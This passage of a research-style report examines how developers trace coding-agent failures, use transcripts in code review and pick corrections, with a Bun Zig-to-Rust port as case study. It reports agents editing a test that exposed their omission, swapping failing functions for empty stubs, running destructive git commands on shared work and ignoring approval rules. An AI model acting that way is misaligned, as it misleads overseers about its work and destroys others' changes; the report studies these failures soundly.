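If a developer has two runs of the same task, one successful and one failed, the point where they diverge may reveal the decision that made the difference. The audit in *SWE-Trail* tested how well models find such points and whether they agree about them. The researchers had run an agent five times on each of 300 coding tasks. It both succeeded and failed on 51 tasks, and 43 remained after they excluded failures caused by timeouts or faults in the collection program. For each task, they chose the successful and failed runs that most resembled each other.

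The auditing model, GLM-5.1, first read both complete runs with their outcomes and looked for the earliest lasting difference that might have mattered. The researchers then hid the outcomes and everything after that difference, and the model judged whether the two situations were comparable and whether both next actions were reasonable. It made these judgments twice, with the runs in opposite order, in case the order influenced the answer.

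GLM-5.1 found a divergence in 40 of the 43 pairs and classified 31 as usable decision points, where both actions were reasonable. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the audit without access to those answers and classified 26 as usable. The two models agreed on whether a divergence existed in 40 of the 43 pairs, but random answers at the same rates would have agreed in about 38, because both models found a divergence in almost every pair.

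The two models agreed much less on which divergences were usable. Only 20 decision points appeared on both lists. Counting the pairs that both models rejected, they agreed on 60.5% of pairs. Chance alone would give about 55%, so kappa was 0.13. The models may have disagreed partly because they placed the split at different steps, but agreement rose only to 64.3% when the researchers held the location fixed for 28 of the pairs.

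The second stage is almost exactly a test of whether two moves belong to $A(h_i)$, the set of reasonable moves that defines a decision. The models usually found where two runs diverged, but they hardly agreed on whether the agent had a real choice there. A developer can use such an audit to find places to read, but should judge the options without relying on the models.

### Why a plausible sequence is not a cause

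A step in a transcript may not have caused the step that follows it, even if the transcript reads that way. In the order export, the agent may have left out the customers without an email address because of its guess about test accounts. But it may simply prefer short fixes, and might have skipped those customers even without the guess. Both explanations fit the transcript equally well. If the second is right, telling the agent that these customers are real may not change what it does.

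In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that a label assigned by reading a finished transcript cannot show whether something caused a failure or merely occurred alongside it. They cite an earlier study in which verification was often missing or poor in successful runs too.

Counting labels over many runs doesn't solve this. In a collection of attacks on agents, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived through the responses of outside services, but 84.6% of the benchmark's tasks delivered the attack that way. The first figure therefore mainly reflects how the designers built the benchmark, not how dangerous these responses are.

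Testing a causal claim requires changing the suspected cause and running the agent again. Researchers seldom do this from the middle of a run. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures, each model found at most three that restored a working intermediate state and let the same agent continue.

### Replaying from a recorded step

Shah's program, Causal Agent Replay, restores the information the agent had before a chosen step, changes one thing and lets the agent continue. It can generate the step again, force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the earlier conversation or switch to another model. A developer could use it to remove the guess about test accounts and see whether the agent still skips the customers. It can also test a proposed rule for the agent.

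The simplest test is to redraw a step many times and measure how often the bad outcome returns. Redrawing one step also redraws every later step, so an earlier step can wrongly appear to be the source of the fault. Suppose only step 5 matters, and the agent gets it wrong half the time. Redrawing step 2 will fix half of the failed runs, because the agent gets another chance at step 5. Redrawing step 5 also fixes half, and redrawing step 6 fixes none. Shah's rule is therefore to blame the latest step at which redrawing still makes a clear difference.

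Shen and colleagues measured the agent's chances along the whole run. Let $V(h_i)$ be the chance that the agent succeeds if it continues from just before round $i$. The loss at that round is

$$\Delta_i = V(h_i) - V(h_{i+1}).$$

Suppose a developer restarts the order-export agent 20 times from just before it decides to skip the customers, and 14 of the exports contain every order. Another 20 restarts from just after the decision produce only 3 complete exports. The decision lowered the estimated chance of a complete export from 70% to 15%. The developer can define success as whatever they wanted from the export, even if the original tests didn't check it.

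Shen and colleagues did this for 47 failed coding runs by an agent using Qwen3.6-27B, with an average of 331 restarts per run. They compared the results with the first mistakes that GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3 had marked. In only 7 of 188 answers did the models pick the step where the agent's chances dropped most. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chances didn't drop at all. In 43 cases, the marked step came after the run was practically lost.

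These results don't prove that the marked steps were sound. $V$ reflects how the agent usually behaves, so a mistake it makes almost every time causes no drop in $V$, because the agent's chances were already low. The location of the largest loss was also uncertain in many runs. The 66% finding is firmer, since it comes largely from restarts just before and just after the marked steps.

Wang and colleagues got a very different result when annotators corrected the marked step in 30 of their runs and let the agent continue. All 30 runs then succeeded. A good correction gives the agent information it didn't have, so correcting other steps might also have rescued the runs. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a similar test, in which a model proposes several corrections and a step counts as responsible if any of them leads to success. These tests show where help would have worked, whereas redrawing a step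 shows whether the agent would normally have done better without help.

### The limits of replay

A single replay is weak evidence, because the same model can act differently each time. Shah notes that hosted models vary even on settings meant to remove randomness. If 3 of 8 replays succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 14% to 69%. Measuring every step is too expensive for ordinary development. To test one suspected decision, Shen and colleagues used at least 16 restarts on each side of it, or at least 32 in total, which may be practical when the mistake is serious.

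The environment also has to match the original. Shen and colleagues reran the recorded commands in a fresh container and checked the files and outputs after every step. They could rebuild only 70 of 94 runs, because the others printed values that changed each time. These were benchmark tasks without network access, but a developer's session may depend on a database or an outside service that has changed since. Replaying a command that sends an email would also send another one. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools for this reason.

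A snapshot can be incomplete even if it seems to restore correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, and restored each state several times. The restored copies all behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The snapshots hadn't recorded the random number generator's position, and restoring it removed every difference. Comparing the copies with one another wouldn't have revealed the problem, nor would comparing final scores, which were the same in every case.

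Editing only the conversation can create another mismatch. If the developer removes the guess about test accounts but leaves the changed `exporter.py` in place, the agent continues from a state that would be very unlikely in a real run. The developer has to either start the replay from a point before the file changed or also restore the file.

Ullrich and colleagues warn that decisions can also interact. In the order export, the agent skipped the customers and then changed the test that had exposed the omission. If it had left the test alone, it might have fixed the code, so it may have taken both decisions to produce the wrong export. Testing them one at a time would count part of the damage twice.

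Shah divides responsibility with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a step's effect over every combination of the other steps. Take a failure that needs two mistakes, each of which the agent repeats 30% of the time when it gets another try. If both steps are redrawn, the run fails 9% of the time. Keeping one original mistake raises this to 30%, and keeping both makes failure certain. The share of each step is

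$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.30 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.30)\big] = 0.455.$$

The two shares add up to 0.91, the difference between 9% and 100%. Testing each step while keeping the other mistake would give 0.70 for each, or 1.40 in total. In an artificial case with the same total, Shah's program estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45. Shah tested the program's accuracy only on artificial cases like this one, where the right answer was known. The number of combinations doubles with each suspected decision, so ten decisions give 1,024, and the program has to estimate the shares from a sample.

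## Using the transcript to find faults in the finished code

A transcript can also help a reviewer who only wants to know whether the code is sound. The reviewer treats the agent's plans, failed tests and claims as hints about where the code may be weak, then checks the code itself. The reviewer can demonstrate a fault without working out what led the agent to it, which is the hardest part of tracing a failure to its source. The main evidence that this works comes from Luo and colleagues, who gave reviewing agents the same code with and without the transcript.

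### From a claim to a test

The cattrs case shows how a hint in the transcript can lead to a finding. The agent had to add a conversion mode that keeps an object's valid fields when others fail. The existing code built either the whole object or nothing, so the agent left it unchanged and wrote a second code path. It said the new path would still pass each field to the hooks developers registered, which would preserve their custom behaviour.

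The agent's message was useful only for suggesting what to test. A reviewer who took it as evidence would have concluded that hooks still worked, and might have done worse than one who had never read it. The fault was also in the diff, but a new conversion path can break many things, so a reviewer with only the diff has less reason to check hooks first.

### How the study worked

To measure whether such hints help in general, Luo and colleagues needed code, its transcripts and a list of known problems. They first looked at public projects that use Entire to log their sessions, but found few human review comments on the code, so they made their own list.

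They used DeepSWE, a benchmark that Epoch AI describes as 113 original, long tasks in 91 active open-source repositories. A hand-written program called the verifier checks whether the finished code behaves correctly. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, each task also has a reference solution that the agent can't see. Three coding agents, based on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each attempted every task, producing 339 implementations.

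GPT-5.6 Sol then compared each implementation with the reference solution and the task description, and wrote review comments on the implementation. This gave 882 reference comments: 355 on GPT-5.5's code, 342 on Gemini's and 185 on GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Luo and colleagues tested this way of writing comments on 100 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that are reviewed before merging. They gave a model the versions from before and after the review, but not the reviewers' comments. On average, it recovered 81% of the 126 human comments, and everything it wrote matched a human comment. For Alamofire, a Swift networking library, it inferred from one changed condition that the first version might not build on Linux or Windows, which a human reviewer had also pointed out.

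This was probably easier than writing the DeepSWE comments. The changes in a pull request's second version are responses to the reviewers, so they show almost exactly what the reviewers said. A DeepSWE reference solution is someone else's answer to the same request. An implementation can differ from it and still be right, so some of the 882 comments may describe a different design instead of a fault.

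GPT-5.6 Sol also did the reviewing, through the review commands of Codex CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Three sets of code and two review programs make six configurations. The measure is recall:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sum_i G_i}$$

$G_i$ is the number of reference comments on task $i$, and $C_i$ is the number of them that the reviewer's comments matched. Two comments match if the fix for one would also largely resolve the other. For example, when Codex CLI reviewed GPT-5.5's code from the diff, it matched 99 of 355 reference comments, or 27.89%. The averages below weight the six configurations equally.

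### What the transcript added

Reviewers found 23.03% of the reference comments when they had the diff and the repository, and 25.87% when they also had the full transcript. Recall rose in four configurations and fell in the two that reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol's code, but by only two comments and one comment out of 185.

The reviewers had retrieved only about a tenth of the transcript's text, so Luo and colleagues tried four ways of making it easier to use:

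- **Messages.** The reviewer gets everything the developer and the agent wrote, in order, without the tool calls or their results.
- **Self-selected signals.** The reviewer gets the full transcript. Before opening the code, it lists the requirements in the request and picks out whatever evidence it thinks will help.
- **Evidence-linked map.** Before opening the code, the reviewer turns the transcript into a fixed list of facts and questions, each citing the entry it came from. It then investigates the questions with at most ten focused checks. A separate pass looks for problems starting from the code.
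- **Code-first adversarial scrutiny.** The reviewer examines the code first, then reads the transcript for claims and test results that challenge its first assessment.

The reviewer that found the FastAPI router fault was following a map entry about whether the agent's earlier repair still worked when routers were nested or reused. The entry listed the function to examine and a proposed test, which was to attach one router to two parents with opposite settings, though a simpler test was enough.

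The table compares the methods. A failure-linked comment is one that explains why the code failed DeepSWE's verifier. The counts of comments written are totals over all six configurations, and the costs are the lowest and highest of the six configurations' median costs per review.

| Method | Recall | Recall on failure-linked comments | Comments written | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff only | 23.03% | 22.90% | 1,945 | $0.36–0.56 |
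| Messages | 29.03% | 30.81% | 1,890 | $0.45–0.60 |
| Self-selected signals | 27.83% | 31.65% | 1,807 | $0.60–0.91 |
| Evidence-linked map | 30.35% | 40.40% | 1,994 | $1.13–2.06 |
| Code-first scrutiny | 27.08% | 32.49% | 2,145 | $0.71–1.06 |

The map had the highest recall, but Messages came close with much less work. A median review took about two to three minutes with Messages, hardly longer than with the diff alone, and three to seven with the map. At median costs, moving from the diff alone to Messages cost roughly 40 cents for each additional reference comment found, while moving from Messages to the map cost about $25. The map may still be worth paying for where a failure would be expensive, since it did best on the comments that explained failures.

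The map's lead over Messages is also uncertain. Luo and colleagues repeated one configuration, Copilot CLI reviewing GPT-5.5's code, three times. The diff-only reviewers averaged 27.14%, while Messages and the map both averaged 36.71%. Full-transcript review averaged 34.74%, ahead of two of the four special methods. In that configuration, having the transcript improved results by clearly more than they varied between runs, but the way it was presented made little difference.

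The gains depended heavily on which model wrote the code. The map raised recall by 8 to 12 points on code by GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but by less than 3 points on code by GPT-5.6 Sol. Perhaps GPT-5.6 Sol's code had fewer faults that a hint could reveal. Or the reviewer, which was also GPT-5.6 Sol, may have gained little from messages it might have written itself. If the first explanation is right, the method would find less in newer agents' code. A study with different models as coder and reviewer, both as strong as GPT-5.6 Sol, could help tell the explanations apart.

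### How much of the gain came from the request

The comparison is seriously flawed because Luo and colleagues didn't give the diff-only reviewers the task description, which the transcript contains. A reviewer who doesn't know what the developer asked for can spot a crash, but can't easily notice that the agent left out a requirement. GPT-5.6 Sol also had the task description when it wrote the reference comments. Some of the gain may therefore come from reading the developer's one-paragraph task description rather than the agent's work.

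This explanation could apply especially to the failure-linked comments. The verifier tests behaviour that the request describes, so a reviewer who has the request knows what the verifier is likely to test.

Two results suggest that the request isn't the whole explanation. Full-transcript reviewers could read it too, and they gained only 2.83 points on average, though some may have overlooked it among the tool output. All four special methods included the request, yet recall on failure-linked comments reached 40.40% with the map and only 31% to 32% with the others. The map therefore helped beyond supplying the request, possibly through its extra checks or its separate pass through the code. Review with the map used roughly three to six times as many input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) as diff-only review.

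Extra work explains less of the gain from Messages, which used between 0.8 and 1.3 times the input of diff-only review. The main rival explanation for Messages is that the gain comes from seeing the request alone. Luo and colleagues report that 98.74% of the map's questions cite something in the transcript beyond the request, but the request alone could have prompted even a question that cites a tool call. Adding a reviewer that sees the diff and the request but not the rest of the transcript would settle this, and would cost about as much as a diff-only review.

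In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 looked for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts. Reviewers that saw only the finished piece scored 28.6% on F1, which combines recall and precision. Reviewers that also saw the original prompt scored 23.8%, a difference just short of statistical significance. The prompt didn't help, but many of the planted errors, such as runtime bugs and wrong numbers, can be recognised without it. The study therefore doesn't show whether the prompt helps reviewers find omitted requirements.

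More context doesn't always help a reviewer. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) tested eight models on 350 pull requests and found that all of them caught fewer of the issues raised by human reviewers as he added surrounding code and test information. His prompts were only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens long, so the added material may have taken space from more useful text. Even the shortest prompt included a statement of the task, so his results can't isolate the effect of the request either. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT matched 10% of 447 human comments, and adding the files that the code imports made its matches worse. Luo and colleagues' reviewers could open any file, so they needed a reason to look in a particular place more than they needed extra code.

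### False alarms, shared models and small counts

Recall measures only how many of the known problems a reviewer finds, so a reviewer could raise its recall by complaining about more things. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes an experiment in which notes attached to code mainly changed how readily models called it vulnerable, and had less effect on how well they told vulnerable code from safe code. Giving a reviewer the transcript could have a similar effect.

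The comment counts in the table make this unlikely to be the main explanation. Reviewers with Messages wrote slightly fewer comments than diff-only reviewers but matched more reference comments, 545 compared with 428, out of a possible 1,764 across the six configurations. Code-first reviewers wrote the most comments but matched only 505.

Luo and colleagues don't report precision, the share of comments that are correct, because a comment that matches nothing on the reference list may describe a real problem. That is reasonable, but developers still have to spend time reading the wrong comments. Luo and colleagues cite a study by Lin and colleagues in which developers rejected 56.3% of the comments from CodeRabbit, a commercial review agent. Some of the rejected comments were correct but unwanted. A team trying out transcript-informed review should record how many comments its developers act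 on.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the reference comments, reviewed the code, judged the matches and produced a third of the implementations. Since it reviewed under every method, a general preference for its own views wouldn't favour one method over another. But the absolute numbers are doubtful, because any type of fault that GPT-5.6 Sol can't recognise would be missing from both the reference list and the reviews. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) uses tests to check whether a comment leads to a change that fixes the problem, instead of asking a model to match comments. All the review tools it evaluated scored well below human reviewers, though they often wrote more comments.

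The most striking result in the study, the rise from 22.90% to 40.40%, depends on only 51 failure-linked comments, an average of 17 per coding agent. In a typical configuration, 17.5 points would be about three extra comments. A gain is plausible because all four methods improved on the diff, but its size could easily change with another set of tasks.

A map also doesn't replace ordinary review. Over the six configurations, diff-only reviewers matched 140 reference comments that the map reviewers missed, almost a third of all they matched. Chance may explain part of this, since two reviews by the same method would also differ somewhat. Together the two methods matched 714 of the 1,764 reference comments, leaving about 60% that neither found.

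### Whether the agent's account misleads the reviewer

The agent's messages describe the code from its author's point of view. A reviewer who reads that "custom hooks still work" before reading the code may check the hooks less carefully, or may focus on the agent's concerns and neglect the rest of the code. Psychologists call this anchoring, where early information pulls later judgement towards it.

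Reading the code first didn't improve recall in this study, as it should have if anchoring seriously harmed these reviews. Code-first scrutiny had the lowest recall of the four special methods. The fairest comparison is with self-selected signals, because both methods provide the full transcript and differ mainly in when the reviewer consults it. Reviewers who began with the transcript matched 525 reference comments, and those who began with the code matched 505. The instructions differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. It gives no sign that reading the transcript first lowers recall, but anchoring could still have made reviewers miss some faults without lowering the average, if leads from the transcript helped them find others.

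Experiments with people have produced mixed results on whether existing comments help reviewers. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. Developers who started from a ChatGPT review, which listed 42% of the planted problems on average, ended up with a median of 50%, the same as those who started from nothing. They also kept mostly to the lines that ChatGPT had flagged. The paper suggests showing such a review only after the developer has submitted their own. But *First Come First Served* (2022) recounts another experiment, in which an existing comment reminded reviewers of bugs that developers don't usually look for. The researchers had expected a comment about one type of bug to make reviewers overlook others.

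An independent reviewer may be less at risk than the agent that wrote the code. In Song's experiment, a model that reviewed its own work twice in the same session scored 21.7%, well below the 28.6% for a fresh session. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which isn't clearly different from the fresh session's score. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) points out that this last comparison also changes whether the reviewer can see the request, the same problem as in Luo and colleagues' study.

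Model judges tend to approve what they read. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) found this across web, desktop and robot tasks, where judges sometimes caught as few as half of the failures. Detection improved by up to 25 percentage points when the judge wrote down what good behaviour would look like before reading the run. The study didn't cover code review, but a code reviewer can easily do the same by listing what the request demands before reading what the agent claims to have done. The map and self-selected methods both begin with such a list, which may have protected them from anchoring.

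Forensic examiners have a similar rule about order. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes a procedure in which a handwriting expert studies the questioned document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. *Biased and Biasing* explains that even relevant information can bias an examiner, so the procedure delays that information rather than withholding it. A code reviewer following the same rule would read the request and the diff and write down any concerns before opening the agent's messages.

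Meta's review system, ARCTIC, keeps the two kinds of evidence apart (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, *From Code Review to Code Critique*, 2026). One model uses sources such as the conversation, but not the tool calls or the code change, to infer what the developer wanted. Another describes the code change without seeing the conversation or the change's own summary. A third compares the two descriptions and scores how far the code departs from the developer's intent. When the system rated 118 changes on a five-level scale, it matched human annotators 64.4% of the time, and most of its errors were off by one level. On a 100-point scale, engineers who saw the score improved their next version by 5.76 points more than those who didn't, but they had chosen to use the new interface and may have been more careful anyway.

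A team can get some of the same protection by running two reviews, one with only the request and the diff and one with the messages added, and testing the concerns from both. At Luo and colleagues' prices, a diff-only review plus a Messages review costs about $0.80 to $1.10, less than a single review with the map. They measured how much the map review overlaps with diff-only review but didn't do the same for the Messages review, so it isn't known how many more faults this pair would find.

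## Choosing which correction to make

A developer who has found a decision they disagree with still has to choose what to change. In the invented order export example, the agent left out customers without an email address. Editing one line of code would restore them, but the agent might drop records again in the next export. A more general correction could prevent that, but it takes more effort and can affect work that was fine.

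### From one line of code to the model

The table lists the possible corrections, from the most local to the most general.

| Correction | In the order export | Cause it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the code | Write an empty cell for a missing address | A single mistake or unwelcome choice | The developer's time, again at every recurrence |
| Redirect the session | Tell the agent to restore the customers and the old test | A wrong turn in otherwise useful work | Attention while the agent works; no effect on later sessions |
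| Clarify the request | Start again and state that every order must appear | A gap in the request | A second run and a longer request |
| Add a standing instruction | Put the same sentence in CLAUDE.md | A fact or preference missing from the repository | More text in every session, which can go out of date or clash with a task |
| Add a test or an enforced check | Compare the orders in the database with the rows in the file | A rule that the agent has but breaks | Writing and maintaining it; false alarms |
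| Change tools or defaults | Provide an export function that always writes every order | A project where the easy way is the wrong way | Engineering work that affects everyone on the project |
| Retrain the model | Reward agents for reporting the records they leave out | A habit that appears in many projects | Available only to whoever trains the model; affects all its users |

The first three corrections repair the current work. Editing by hand is often quickest when the agent has done too much. Tang and colleagues found that developers took over in 13.33% of the visible resolutions of overreach, more than for any other symptom. This is probably because clicking undo is easier than describing a rollback. Redirecting the session keeps what the agent has learned about the project, but it also keeps its guess that the customers were test accounts. If that guess has shaped several files, starting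 over with a clearer request may work better.

The other four corrections affect later runs. A standing instruction can supply a fact that the agent can't find in the repository. It helps less when the agent acts before looking, because the agent could already have found the answer. Tang and colleagues attribute 41.01% of wrong diagnoses to acting before looking.

Most developers can't retrain a model and can at best report a problem to the company that makes it. Training is also better for correcting habits that nearly everyone dislikes, such as claiming success without checking, than for matching individual preferences, because developers who want "none" in a cell use the same model as those who want it blank.

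### Whether another instruction helps

Adding a standing instruction takes a minute and is common practice. Codex and several other agents read a file called AGENTS.md, which does the same job as CLAUDE.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public repositories with such a file.

Tang and colleagues attributed 73.68% of constraint violations to agents failing to follow an instruction they had clearly received, so repeating such an instruction in CLAUDE.md may not help. But the study's cause labels are uncertain, and this one was a catch-all. The figure also doesn't measure how often agents obey instructions, because the data include only violations.

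Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, counted the instructions agents followed as well as those they violated. They collected 621 versions of instruction files from public repositories and 6,541 commits that agents had made under them. A language model turned each instruction into a script that checks whether a commit complies. Of the 2,053 instructions the researchers could check, agents followed 54.4% in every relevant commit, 8.3% in some, and 37.3% in none.

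The split is probably less sharp than it looks. Half the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer, and about a quarter had just one, so their score could only be 0% or 100%. When the researchers inspected 94 of the scripts, 27 didn't faithfully check the instruction. Some treated an example from the file as a strict requirement, which makes agents look worse. Many scripts also gave a pass by default when they found no evidence, which makes agents look better. Every commit came from a project that had the file, so the results don't show how often the agents would have done the same without it.

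Among the larger categories, agents complied most with instructions about building and running the project (69.9% on average) and least with those about the development process (34.0%). Voria and colleagues had to leave out many instructions about procedure, such as running the linter (a program that checks code style), because the committed files don't show whether the agent followed them. A transcript records whether the agent ran the linter, so a team that reads transcripts can check rules that Voria and colleagues couldn't.

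In a controlled experiment, Gloaguen and colleagues tested four agents with and without instruction files on 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written such files. With the developers' files, the success rate was 2.4% higher on average, a difference small enough to be chance, and costs rose by up to 19%. Model-written files did no better than no file and raised costs by 20% to 23%. The developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones.

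The agents in this experiment did follow instructions, at least about tools. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. An instruction to use a particular tool is easy to follow, which may be why this result seems to contradict Tang and colleagues. Many of the violations in their data concern rules that apply throughout a session, such as marking a task as done only after the developer approves.

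*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its tasks without any instructions and 55.6% with the project's context file. Codex solved 58.8% without instructions and 56.9% with the file. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. In Khatri's simulation, it would have detected even a 30-point difference only 57% of the time. The near misses are more informative. In one, the task called for renewing a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure, a mistake that no fact about the repository would have prevented.

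Both experiments measured whether the code passed tests, but a developer who adds a rule because they dislike a choice wants the agent to choose differently. Khatri gives an example in which a project's file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and the work took 23% less time. This result comes from five tasks, and Khatri noticed it only afterwards, but one would expect such a specific warning about a slow step to work.

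Studies conflict more generally on whether AGENTS.md files make agents more efficient. Voria and colleagues cite a study by Lulla and colleagues in which having the file was associated with a 28.6% shorter runtime, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found more steps and higher costs. The file's content may explain part of the difference, since telling an agent to avoid slow tests shortens its run and telling it to test more thoroughly lengthens it.

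Rearranging the configuration file may not make agents follow a rule they ignore. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, where a target instruction appeared, whether the file was split into several, and whether there were contradictory instructions. None of these had a detectable effect on compliance across 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The target instruction was to add a trivial annotation to the code, though, so the result might not hold for rules that require judgement.

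An instruction can also make an agent perform worse. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four agents the same 278-word instruction file and a set of small web applications to extend. One line of the file asked for idempotency keys, which let a server recognise a repeated request. Another told the agent to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks didn't ask for the keys. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex CLI added the keys, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. It scored 100% with a neutral file of the same length, so the drop came from the file's wording rather than from having a file.

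Because Dhuri's applications had only about 60 to 125 lines of code, one misreading could make half the tests fail, so the size of the drop means little for a real project. But Dhuri hadn't planned the clash or noticed it in advance, and three of the four agents would never have revealed it.

### Enforced checks and better defaults

If the agent already has the rule and breaks it, a program can enforce the rule. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a tool that uses language models to turn an instruction file into such programs. To enforce a ban on `npm run compile`, for example, the tool puts a script called `npm` where the shell will find it before the real one. The script passes permitted commands to the real one and blocks the banned command with a message containing the rule and the alternative. Other checks scan the code for forbidden patterns or trace which modules import which.

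Sharma tested this on 300 benchmark tasks with an agent based on GPT-5.2, in three set-ups. In one, the agent had only the instruction file. In the other two, it also got up to five rounds of feedback, either from a model that criticised its changes or from the checks.

| Set-up | Final changes without a violation | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| File and a model as critic | 50.3% | 52.3% |
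| File and enforced checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The first column overstates the benefit of the checks, because Sharma graded all three set-ups with the same checks that gave the feedback in the third. A hand inspection of 384 violations that the checks had flagged in existing code found 82.81% to be real, so roughly one alarm in six was false. The second column is based on the benchmark's own tests, so it is better evidence that the checks did no harm to the code overall. The checks increased the average time per task from 328 seconds to 422.

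Tang and colleagues found that among visibly resolved problems, agents had corrected 20.21% of malformed commands by themselves, far above the average for all problems. Immediate, specific feedback probably explains much of the difference. The shell returns an error when a command is malformed, but an agent gets no error message when it breaks a promise to ask for approval.

How well a check works depends on how it interprets the rule. ContextCov interprets vague rules strictly, so "use pnpm" blocks npm and two other package managers in every folder. Sharma argues that the developer should then write a more precise rule. That is reasonable for a team with time to do so, but false alarms also interrupt the agent during work that nobody objected to. Many of the rules developers care about, such as reporting any records left out, are also hard to express as a program.

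Changing the agent's surroundings can make both the rule and the check unnecessary. Khatri's project warned agents about its slow test suite. It could instead make the standard test command run only the quick tests and give the full suite a longer name. Agents would then run the quick tests by habit, and so would a new colleague who hadn't read the file. The order export needs a shared function that writes every order and leaves missing fields empty. The agent could still write its own export code, but using the function would be less work.

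### The Bun port

Jarred Sumner had to choose between these corrections repeatedly, on a much larger scale, when he used Claude Code to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun, which he created, runs JavaScript and includes a package manager and other tools. It had 535,496 lines of Zig code, and he wanted it in Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the kinds of memory errors that Bun had. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the translation, which took 11 days. Sumner discloses that he works for Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and had bought Bun, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

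The work used about 50 workflows, each a loop in which one agent wrote or repaired code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied their findings. The reviewing agents saw only the change, not the author's reasoning. Up to 64 agents worked at once. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the workflows' outputs by hand. When he found a problem, he had Claude edit the loop instead of repairing the code himself.

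Sumner began with three hours of discussion about how to express Zig patterns in Rust, which Claude wrote up as a guide for the other agents. He then tried the loop on three files before starting it on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, one agent ran `git stash`, which sets uncommitted changes aside. Another ran the command that brings them back, and then one ran `git reset --hard`, which discards them. The agents were interfering with one another's work because they shared a folder. Giving each agent its own copy of the folder would have removed the cause, but the copies wouldn't fit on the disk. Sumner instead had the workflow forbid every Git command except committing a specific file, and later divided the work among four copies.

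The agents also misread a request to get all the parts to compile. They replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner gave the reviewing agents a new rule: if a workaround needs a paragraph of justification, the code is wrong. He reports that both habits stopped within a few hours. Because the reviewing agents would apply the rule to every change, it was closer to an enforced check than to a reminder for the agent writing the code.

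The third problem was that some of Bun's tests start thousands of processes or write gigabytes to disk. According to the post on Bun's website, this needed stronger isolation than instructions could provide, so he used a Linux feature to limit the memory and processor time that tests could take. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

Bun's test suite, with more than a million assertions, passed on all platforms before Sumner merged the new code. He reports that no test had been skipped or deleted. The post lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one, an assertion contained a necessary step. Rust removes that kind of assertion and its contents from release builds, so the feature worked in debug builds but broke for users.

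Another regression is closer to the silent decisions that transcript reviewers look for. The original code allowed for 8.4 million stored file names. An agent gave one setting a smaller number and commented that it was a stand-in until a later phase supplied the real value. The stand-in was forgotten, and the limit dropped to 270,272, which real projects reached. Searching the new code for words like "stand-in" might have found the problem before any user did.

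Changing the loop made sense here because the same loop would process hundreds more files. Sumner also had a test suite that could detect most mistakes and, because it was written in a third language, ran unchanged on the new code. A developer with a single faulty export has neither advantage. No one repeated the port with hand repairs, so we can't tell from the account how much the method contributed compared with the model, the tests or the budget, which came to about $165,000 at list prices. Outside confirmation is limited. Sumner says Claude Code has used the Rust version since June 2026, and Willison (2026) found a then unreleased version number of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code. This supports the claim that the Rust version shipped, but isn't evidence of the code's quality.

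### A procedure for choosing

An ordinary team can follow the same reasoning with fewer runs, starting by naming the cause. In the order export, the request was incomplete, but the agent also didn't use evidence that would have supplied the missing information. A more careful developer would replay the step to confirm the cause before putting much work into a general correction.

Next the developer checks whether the problem recurs. Suppose a search of three months of transcripts finds 40 runs that involved an export, and in six of them the agent left out records without being asked to. If this had happened only once, the developer would only edit the line.

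The correction should then be the narrowest one that covers every recurrence. An instruction in CLAUDE.md never to drop records would cover all six, but it would also apply to an agent whose task is to delete duplicates. A test that compares the number of orders in the database with the number of rows in the file covers the six exports and little else. Since the agent rewrote a failing test last time, the project's automatic checks should run a copy of the new test that the agent can't edit.

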